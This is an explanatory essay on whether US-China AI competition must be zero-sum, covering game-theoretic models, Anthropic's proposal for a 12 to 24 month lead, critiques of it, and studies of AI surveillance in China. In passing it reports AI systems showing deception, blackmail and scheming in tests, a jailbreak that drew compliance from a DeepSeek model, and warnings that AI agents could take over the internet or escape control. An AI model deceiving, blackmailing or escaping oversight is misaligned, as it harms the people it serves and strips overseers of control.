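# US-China competition over AI: whether it can avoid becoming zero-sum, and what keeping a qualitative edge would require

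## What "zero-sum" and "qualitative edge" mean in AI competition

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard it as a source of national power. American politicians commonly describe the relationship as a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Others also want an American lead but think both countries can still gain from trade, science and agreements against shared dangers. Much of the argument between them depends on two terms. A contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, so that no agreement can leave both better off. A qualitative edge means having better systems, as opposed to more of them.

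### The technology

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the outputs are good. Training a model and running it for users both take compute, the processing power of AI chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models. Anthropic sells such models and stands to gain if Washington keeps chips from its Chinese competitors. But according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the view is common in Silicon Valley and less so in China, where several prominent scientists doubt that adding more compute is the way to human-level AI.

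Some companies keep their models' weights, or trained parameters, secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of the stronger model's ability for much less money. Export controls require a government licence to sell or provide listed technology abroad. The American controls that matter most for AI cover advanced chips and the machines that make them.

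### Two games

Game theorists describe a contest as a table of choices and payoffs. Suppose each government can either race, putting speed above everything, or restrain itself, and that each cares only about who ranks first. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, and the second is the Chinese.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
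| **US races** | +2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The two sides' payoffs add up to zero in every cell. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, each gets 0, and a treaty of mutual restraint would also give each 0, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

The second table shows a stag hunt, a game named after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. The numbers come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the game a trust dilemma and applies it to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task.

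| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here both sides do best by holding back together, and neither gains by cheating if the other holds back, since racing would earn it 2 instead of 10. But a side that expects the other to race should race too, since that earns 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better whenever *p* exceeds one in nine. If the payoff for mutual restraint falls from 10 to 3, the threshold rises to one in two. Katzke and Futerman rely on this relationship when they argue that inspectors need not catch every violation for an agreement to hold, because the worse a race looks beside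 mutual restraint, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

A different change to the payoffs turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 12 instead of 2, each side would race whatever it expected of the other, and both would end up with 1 when they could have had 10. Much of the dispute about an AI race is therefore about the value of reaching superintelligence alone. Katzke and Futerman put it low. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, they reason, rivals would have cause to attack the project before it was finished, a loss of control would threaten the owner as much as anyone, and the few people in charge of the system could overturn democracy at home. Yet they also give an example in which racing is rational. A government that sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own system,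 and a 20 percent risk that China will build one if it abstains, will go ahead. They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the broader aim of keeping a general technological advantage, which in their view need not involve such a race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the game the two powers are in as dependent on several factors, including the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and how sure anyone is that superintelligence can be built. If losing control seems to do little harm, both sides race, especially when they are nearly level. If it seems ruinous, each side pauses regardless of what the other does. Between these extremes, some conditions produce a stag hunt. Others should worry a leader, because the country in front pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. Two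 of the paper's authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model gives conditions for a pause but doesn't establish whether governments perceive the risk in the way those conditions require.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, apply the stag hunt to AI in general. The two University of Hong Kong philosophers wrote in *Fortune* after Trump had allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China for a 25 percent fee, which critics called a sell-out of national security. They argue that a race needs a prize only one side can enjoy, whereas people can use an AI model, such as one of DeepSeek's, without taking it from anyone else. Their "stag" consists of avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overrates the threat from the other, and the commercial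 benefit to the public in both countries.

Babic and Wong are right about the software, but that doesn't show that the whole contest is a stag hunt. A stag hunt is defined by the order of its payoffs, which they assert without estimating. A government worried about its military position can accept everything they write about DeepSeek and still see military advantage as something only one side can hold.

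### Relative and absolute gains

That worry has a long history in the study of international relations. A state makes an absolute gain if it is better off than before, and a relative gain if it does better than its rival. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* describes how this distinction separates two schools. Institutionalists assume that states focus mainly on absolute gains and expect a good deal of cooperation, while structural realists assume that states focus largely on relative gains and expect conflict. The Open University's *Relative gains* quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that even large gains for both parties do not lead them to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

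The stag hunt turns into the first table if each side counts only the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Mutual restraint, formerly 10, 10, becomes 0, 0. Racing alone becomes +2, −2, and mutual racing becomes 0, 0. Only what the players care about has changed, but they no longer have a reason to cooperate. The Open University's *Zero-sum interactions* says that pursuing relative gains makes every interaction zero-sum, but adds that even many realists do not think states care only about relative gains. They expect this concern to be strongest towards a powerful and hostile rival.

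Mutual restraint can survive even when each side puts considerable weight on its rival's gains. If each side values an outcome at its own payoff minus a fraction *r* of its rival's, mutual restraint is worth 10 − 10*r*, while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 2. Restraint therefore remains a stable outcome until *r* reaches 0.8, when each government minds its rival's gain four-fifths as much as it values its own. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds more generally that concern for relative gains blocks cooperation between two rivals, but matters much less where the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less again with more than two competitors. In AI, two countries are well ahead of the rest, which is the less favourable case for cooperation. Whether the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma is an open question.

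Whether AI competition is zero-sum also depends on what is at stake, because the competition covers several things. Military rank is close to zero-sum, since one country can only rise if another falls, but both sides can still lose together. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could push governments towards automated nuclear decisions and make each fear that the other is about to pull ahead. A war that started that way would leave both sides worse off.

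Market share is zero-sum in one sense, because shares always add up to 100 percent. But the market can grow, and buyers gain from cheaper products whoever sells them. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, defined victory in terms of market share, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, also says that America wins by sharing its technology. The publication Transformer, which reports both statements, traces much of the talk of a race in Washington to companies that wanted contracts, lighter regulation or investment. Transformer's own main funder has close links with Anthropic, which is on the opposite side from Nvidia on chip sales.

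A drug that researchers in either China or the US find with AI will cure patients in both countries. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, put disaster response and pandemic prevention in the same class, as uses that lag behind and would benefit from joint work. Both countries would also benefit from avoiding accidents. Rendall and colleagues argue that if people lost control of a very capable system, the country that built it would suffer along with its rival, so each has a selfish interest in the safety of the other's AI.

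These stakes are hard to separate in policy because the chips that run a search for new drugs can also run software for picking targets. A government that fears the military use may therefore block the medical one too. Katzke and Futerman concede that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable, so they see little hope for arms control over AI as a whole.

### The qualitative edge in American law

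The phrase "qualitative edge" comes from defence policy, and its best-known use concerns Israel. Chandler explains in *Israel's Qualitative Military Edge Versus Potential Technological Compromise* that Israel has always had fewer soldiers than its potential enemies combined, so its survival depends on having better soldiers and equipment. The United States had followed that principle for decades before Congress wrote it into law in the *Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008*. The Act defines Israel's "qualitative military edge" as its ability to counter and defeat any credible conventional threat from a single state, a coalition or a non-state group "while sustaining minimal damages and casualties". Israel must be able to do so through superior military means, including weapons, communications, intelligence and surveillance, which it must possess "in sufficient quantity".

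The Act requires the president to assess the edge continuously and report to Congress every four years. Whenever the executive branch certifies a proposed arms sale to a Middle Eastern country other than Israel, it must include a finding that the sale will not harm Israel's edge. The law protects Israel's lead over its neighbours but still allows arms sales to them, and the United States has made many.

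Congress defined Israel's qualitative edge as the ability to win with few losses, whereas people who discuss AI usually measure a lead in months or test scores without saying what it would let the leader do. The definition also covers quantity, which matters because a slightly better system in small numbers may lose to a slightly worse one in large numbers. The analogy fails in one important respect. Israel's neighbours buy weapons from the United States, which can decide what they get, but China builds its own models and, increasingly, its own chips.

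### A fixed margin or the largest possible lead

American policy towards China once followed a similar rule. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, described it as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed "to stay only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in key technologies. He ended that policy in a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), saying the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies on which many others depend, including the most advanced processing and memory chips. Within weeks the administration issued sweeping controls on chip sales to China.

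The old rule, which can be called the margin doctrine, was to stay a fixed distance ahead and keep trading older technology. The new one, the maximum-lead doctrine, is to get as far ahead as possible, including by holding the rival back. Both aim at a qualitative edge, and people who call for American "leadership" in AI often do not specify which they mean. Under the margin doctrine, Chinese progress does not harm the United States until it reduces the margin, and as the frontier advances, more technology becomes old enough to sell. Under the maximum-lead doctrine, the goal is the widest possible gap, so every Chinese advance in the listed technologies counts as an American loss, and the policy itself produces the zero-sum situation shown in the first table.

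Supporters of the maximum lead can reasonably reply that a couple of generations may have been enough when better chips meant better computers. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a small lead might quickly grow large or vanish, and nobody can say in advance what margin is safe. Sullivan also limited the rule to certain technologies, which leaves room for ordinary trade in everything else. He does not think the rule leads to conflict. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the Biden approach as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition".

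Defenders of the margin doctrine tend to overlook that two countries cannot both be a couple of generations ahead of each other. Even this milder policy requires China to accept second place in the technologies concerned, so it avoids a zero-sum contest only if Beijing values what it gets in return, such as trade or safety, more than it minds being second.

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, make the best open-weight models but are some months behind the American companies. The United States has a lead of some kind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks advocates of a lead, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" It also matters what the United States gives up for its lead, and whether it can keep that lead without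 giving China reason to treat every American gain as a Chinese loss.

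## The proposal for a 12 to 24 month democratic lead

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay proposing an "entente" that would keep the lead and still share the gains. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, expand its AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use this lead, even a temporary one, to build military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in return for support in promoting democracy. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the central passage of the proposal in order to attack it.

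Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off agreeing to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

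Both sides could gain from this in absolute terms, since a rival that accepted would get the medicines and the economic growth. But it would have to accept second place. The coalition also aims to promote democracy, which threatens the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and rulers who expect the bargain to end their rule have little reason to take it. Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives the Party more cause for suspicion. In it, he gives high priority to helping democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises, without quite adopting it, the idea that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once AI is powerful enough.

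The June 2026 version is more inviting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, deny them to outsiders, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and spread the economic benefits. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs. Less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. The essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. Amodei wants the lead because of this disparity, which also gives any other government a reason to take large risks to avoid being behind.

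### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *2028* is the company's fullest case for a 12 to 24 month democratic lead. It came out on 14 May 2026, when Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder points out in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

1. Authoritarian governments have needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how much of it they can do. Powerful AI may remove that limit.
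2. Frontier AI will shift the military balance, because a government can put a new capability into the field within weeks, and because AI speeds up research on other important technologies.
3. A neck-and-neck race pushes companies to release models without proper safety checks and makes governments reluctant to regulate them.
4. Compute decides who leads. Democracies have far more of it, and Chinese developers stay close only by evading the export controls and distilling American models.
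5. Talks with Beijing about AI safety go best when the United States has a large lead.

The proposal is for the United States and its allies to close off both evasion and distillation now, to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Repression, war and safety are the reasons for wanting a lead, and the claim about compute is meant to show that a lead is attainable. Without the claim about talks, the proposal would simply be a plan to win. The argument also depends on timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by 2028, so it thinks the chance to secure a lead may soon pass.

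The proposal's evidence is strongest on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also argues that the advantage compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the resulting models increasingly help build their successors. Its main evidence on military power is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in the Firefox browser in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

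The safety argument for a lead depends on the claim that a close race makes developers take fewer precautions than they otherwise would. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show this, though it does suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in which testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

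Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption (who puts AI to best use at home), global distribution (whose systems the world economy runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval). It considers intelligence the most important, and the proposed 12 to 24 month lead is in intelligence alone. It then describes two scenarios for 2028.

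| | Commanding American lead | Neck-and-neck race |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese models** | 12 to 24 months behind, and falling further back | A few months behind |
| **Chips** | Tighter controls widen the compute gap | China buys, smuggles or remotely uses American chips |
| **World market** | Most countries run on American AI, and Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
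| **Cybersecurity** | Democracies repair their systems and push Chinese hackers out | Chinese hackers gain further access to infrastructure in most countries |
| **Rules for AI** | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still behind American ones. Anthropic puts the current American lead at several months or more, so the gap between models in that scenario looks much like the gap in 2026. The harm comes from the Chinese state adopting AI faster than its rivals and from cheap Chinese systems spreading abroad. Anthropic argues that better models also win customers, so a lead in intelligence helps in the other areas of competition. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them more quickly and widely, so a country could have a two-year lead in the laboratory and still lose to a rival that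 did this.

Anthropic asks American policymakers to close the gaps in the export controls, including smuggling, the use of foreign data centres, and the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. It also wants them to restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for instance with a law making clear that large-scale covert copying is illegal. Finally, it asks them to promote exports of American AI, partly to deny Chinese companies the foreign customers they need.

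The proposal follows the maximum-lead doctrine, although a target of 12 to 24 months sounds like the margin doctrine. The lead in Anthropic's good scenario is still growing in 2028, and one stated purpose of the controls is to lower China's "compute ceiling". Anthropic names no lead at which the United States could relax the controls, and Amodei rejects selling China any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres during what he considers the critical years. The good scenario also leaves Chinese companies almost none of the market.

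### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, replied within weeks in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions.

In January 2025 Amodei forecast AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and Ding asks why the date has moved to 2028. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast. Ding's better point is that export controls may hasten China's development of its own advanced chips and push suppliers into arrangements that future controls cannot reach. These losses matter much more if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power than if it takes two, because the United States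 would have to live with them while the benefit of a short lead faded. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that little evidence suggests it will catch up.

Ding also doubts that armies could field new AI capabilities in weeks. In his research on earlier general-purpose technologies, he found that electricity took decades to transform militaries, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cites a recent case at OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising the AI. Ding expects a whole army or economy to take far longer to adapt.

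The best reply to Ding is a reader's comment under his article that he barely considers AI speeding up AI research. He allows for the possibility in one sentence before moving on to the OpenAI example. But by January 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially accelerating work on the next models. An AI company can use a better model in its own research at once, without waiting for a ministry or an army to reorganise. If progress doubles in speed, a 12-month lead also covers twice as much improvement. Ding's history is a good guide to drone units and supply depots but a poor one to AI laboratories, or to hacking, where an attacker can exploit a newly discovered weakness the same day. Anthropic's claim of "weeks" for both cyberattacks and drone swarms is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for drone swarms.

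Ding thinks the record suggests that China would put AI to use less effectively than the United States, even if its models were nearly as good. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds in forthcoming work that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. This is a serious problem for a scenario in which most of the damage comes from China adopting AI faster. Anthropic can still answer that it is partly concerned with the police and the security services, and that the average rate across all businesses doesn't measure their adoption.

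Ding also objects to being offered only two futures. He thinks they repeat, in reverse, the mistake of people who once expected the internet to spread democracy. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese infrastructure increases repression under governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. But better tools could still help governments that have embraced it repress more. Ding is more persuasive when he questions whether "American AI" and "Chinese AI" are separate things. The American search company Perplexity has offered its customers a Chinese model from Moonshot AI and a version of a DeepSeek model retrained to remove the censorship.

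Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, makes a related complaint about the entente. It sees the idea as a simplistic contest between good democracies and bad autocracies, and argues that it would strengthen an already dangerous American military. Amodei himself ranks democracies with advanced AI second among his worries about the seizure of power, after the Chinese Communist Party. He wants to ban democracies completely from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, but the lead itself would do nothing to enforce such a ban.

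Ding concedes "some validity" to the fear that the Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Chinese law requires some companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state. But he cites a study that finds the law vague about whom it covers, and he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Neither point removes the worry, because the Party has other ways to pressure a company under its jurisdiction, and even a few months of sole access could matter if defenders didn't know what to repair.

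His answer on distillation is the least substantial of the seven. He warns that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American developers who use similar methods, and he questions whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books should complain about copying. Both points may be fair, but neither establishes how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models.

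The last assumption is that close competition makes AI less safe. Ding calls for more research and cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competing teams increases the danger in some conditions and reduces it in others. That result is about the number of competitors, whereas Anthropic's claim is about the gap between them. Ding also argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments ever want to verify an agreement through devices built into the chips. Inspectors could learn little from such devices in American chips if China had been forced to stop using them. He accepts that the controls may still be worthwhile but thinks Anthropic should have acknowledged this drawback.

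### Anthropic's interest

Besides the chip controls, Anthropic stands to gain from rules against distillation, which would protect its models from being copied cheaply, and from an export drive, which would find it customers. Ding suspects that the company invokes an emergency for its own purposes and relies on policymakers to trust its technical authority. He is also troubled by how little debate the paper provoked. He writes that many of the people best able to criticise it, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy, now work for Anthropic or hope to.

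*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state-run Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes the commercial charge more bluntly. It calls the paper a lobbying document and cites a comparison in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. The newspaper has an obvious interest of its own in discrediting export controls.

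Some of Anthropic's other positions are harder to explain by profit. Amodei wants the government to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to have the power to block their release, rules that would apply to his own company too. A commercial interest is a reason to check Anthropic's claims rather than reject them, especially where it relies on its own experience, as with the speed of AI progress and the extent of distillation.

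### Tegmark and the problem of control

Ding thinks Anthropic exaggerates how soon AI will become powerful. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks powerful AI may well come soon and that nobody will be able to control it. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He calls a race to AGI a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes.

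His case rests on the claim that AGI is likely to arrive before any reliable method of controlling it. He argues that much of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say harmful things, which is different from training it not to have harmful goals. The first AGI will probably also combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such combinations is primitive. If he is right, a longer lead doesn't help by itself, because a coalition that is two years ahead with a system it cannot control will just be the first to lose control.

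Tegmark proposes that countries keep developing "tool AI", systems that people can control and that serve particular goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards for its own protection, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI developers would have to show in numbers that the risk was acceptably low, much as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. Until they could, they would have to keep AGI off the market and stop its riskiest development. The United States and China would later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

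Amodei grants part of the premise. In January 2026 he wrote that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control", and that tests had produced deception, blackmail and scheming. But he denies that theory alone shows that a takeover is inevitable or even probable. In his view, denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a lead, a "buffer" they could use to build powerful AI more carefully, while a common legal framework restrained the race among their own companies.

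This is a reasonable answer only if someone uses the buffer. A country that is 24 months ahead and uses 12 of those months for safety work has 12 left, yet in Anthropic's good scenario the lead keeps growing and American companies keep releasing much stronger models. The United States could use the buffer and still widen its lead if its compute advantage were large enough. Otherwise it would have to choose, and Anthropic doesn't say how a government would make competing companies slow down.

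Tegmark and Amodei's remaining disagreement is over how to weigh the two risks in Katzke and Futerman's example, losing control of one's own system and leaving China to build one. Amodei argued in January that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Tegmark expects China to restrain itself for the same selfish reasons as everyone else. His plan depends on Beijing sharing his estimate of the danger, which he largely assumes.

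Amodei has since moved some way towards him. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) describes a September 2026 essay in which he argued for a global slowdown. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and said global pacing "will require cooperation with China". In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". He still wanted to keep restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines, so his position now depends even more on the claim that a country can hold its rival back and win its cooperation at the same time.

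### Does a large lead make the other side more cooperative?

Anthropic gives no example to support this claim, but the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lent it some weight on the day the paper appeared. The two governments were discussing AI guardrails at the Beijing summit, and Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent attributed China's interest to the American lead and did not think the discussions would be happening if China were ahead.

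He was in a position to know, but he was also defending his own government's policy, and nobody can observe what would have happened if China had been ahead. Anthropic estimated the lead at the time to be several months, well short of 12 to 24. The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) quotes him more fully, as saying that the Chinese are "substantially behind us" but have a very advanced AI industry. By that reasoning, the talks took place partly because China was close enough to matter, and a much larger lead might have given Washington less reason to hold them.

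Other explanations fit equally well. The proposed protocol was meant to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models, and both governments had just seen from Mythos how serious that danger was. Reuters also reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, so the talks coincided with looser controls, not the tighter ones Anthropic recommends.

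In theory, a lead can make the country behind either more or less willing to accept a mutual freeze on AI development. Suppose that country must choose between a freeze and a continued race. Let *L* be the harm to it from staying behind, *c* its chance of catching up if the race continues, and *H* the expected harm to it from a shared disaster caused by racing. A freeze means a certain loss of *L*, while racing means an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*L* + *H*, so it prefers the freeze only if *H* is greater than *c* × *L*.

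A larger lead raises *L*, because being far behind is worse, but it may lower *c*, because catching up is harder. Suppose *H* is 3. With a small lead, where *L* is 4 and *c* is one half, their product is 2, which is less than *H*, so the follower accepts the freeze. If the lead grows until *L* is 10 but the follower still sees a 40 percent chance of catching up, the product is 4 and it refuses. It accepts again if that chance falls to about 10 percent, which makes the product 1. A large lead therefore encourages agreement if the rival has nearly given up hope of closing the gap, but discourages it if the rival feels threatened and still hopes to catch up. China seems closer to the second case, because it has skilled researchers, plentiful energy and a state willing to spend heavily on chips.

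Katzke and Futerman warn that a threatened rival could also attack the leader's project. According to a summary of his views in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, the journalist Robert Wright thinks such an attack could involve bombing data centres or a cyberattack. He takes the point from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Wright recommends "cognitive empathy", his term for understanding how an adversary sees the situation without necessarily sympathising. He argues that each side sees the other as a threat in much the same way.

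Beijing's public reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. But Castillo and Chan also report that Guo called on all parties to work together. They add that China's minister of state security had recently urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, and that Trump and Xi still planned to discuss the subject later that month. The Chinese government seems to want talks about AI risk while rejecting the idea that it should accept second place to have them.

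The answer may therefore depend on what the talks are about. The size of the lead should matter little in talks about keeping powerful models away from terrorists, because neither country would lose its position by cooperating. But a limit on development would require the country that is behind to stay behind, so Beijing would want something in return. Anthropic expects the lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing but doesn't name any restriction that Washington would lift in exchange for cooperation. The only route to American chips that Amodei describes is joining the coalition, which would require the Party to give up AI-powered repression.

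## Evidence on Chinese AI, surveillance and censorship

The Chinese Communist Party has invested heavily in AI-powered repression. Analysts cited by Lawfare estimate that China has more than half of the world's surveillance cameras, and many of them use AI to recognise faces. In recent years the authorities have installed such cameras in apartment buildings, hotels and karaoke bars. A police department in Fujian province said their purpose was "controlling and managing people".

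### Xinjiang

The harshest known use of these systems is in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to most of China's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used with a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The app directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. According to an official bulletin leaked later that year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which China calls education and training centres, and held another 706 as criminal suspects.

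Human Rights Watch found that much of the software followed simple rules, such as flagging a driver whose car was registered to someone else. The detentions are therefore weak evidence of what advanced AI adds to repression. AI also had not yet removed the need for manpower, which Anthropic fears it may do. In Xinjiang in 2017, the state still needed, and found, a great many officers to collect the data, visit the suspects and run the camps.

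American companies helped build these systems. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing network, and that a Chinese company that had once been IBM's agent later sold similar software to police in Xinjiang. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the broader charge that American technology companies abroad often accommodate this kind of government and sometimes actively support it. CNAS is a Washington think tank that wants the United States to extend its AI lead as far as it can, so this admission runs against its general argument.

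### Facial recognition and protest

Measuring what AI adds requires comparing places that have more of it with places that have less. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) does this for facial recognition in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. It matches 9,267 local protests, demands and threats, taken from news reports between 2014 and 2020, with 28,023 contracts between security agencies, such as the police, and companies that make facial recognition. The contracts come from a Ministry of Finance database of nearly three million government contracts.

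The economists first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, security agencies' purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest might not have caused the increase, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology. To address this, they used data on the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a city's residents join in, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition three months later. When the economists counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

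It is harder to tell whether the purchases work. Police buy most where protest is most common, so a simple comparison could suggest that the technology does nothing or even increases unrest. The economists instead tested whether weather that usually brings people out to protest did so less where the police already had more AI. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI. The effect fell by at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had no clear effect, which counts against the explanation that modern, well-run cities have fewer protests anyway.

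Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This finding supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim about manpower, and is the closest anyone has come to measuring it.

The evidence that unrest drives purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest. Although the weather is close to random, a prefecture's stock of police AI is not, and a force that buys a lot of it may also be tougher in ways that don't show up in contracts. The economists checked for past unrest, police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders, none of which explained the result. Still, the estimate is imprecise, and in some versions it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also depends on news reports, so if well-equipped police are better at keeping protests out of the news,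 the data would undercount them. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the results look similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's purchases of police AI. The study is therefore least informative about Xinjiang, where surveillance is most severe. Beraja and colleagues claim that AI provides part of the state's power to coerce, not that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

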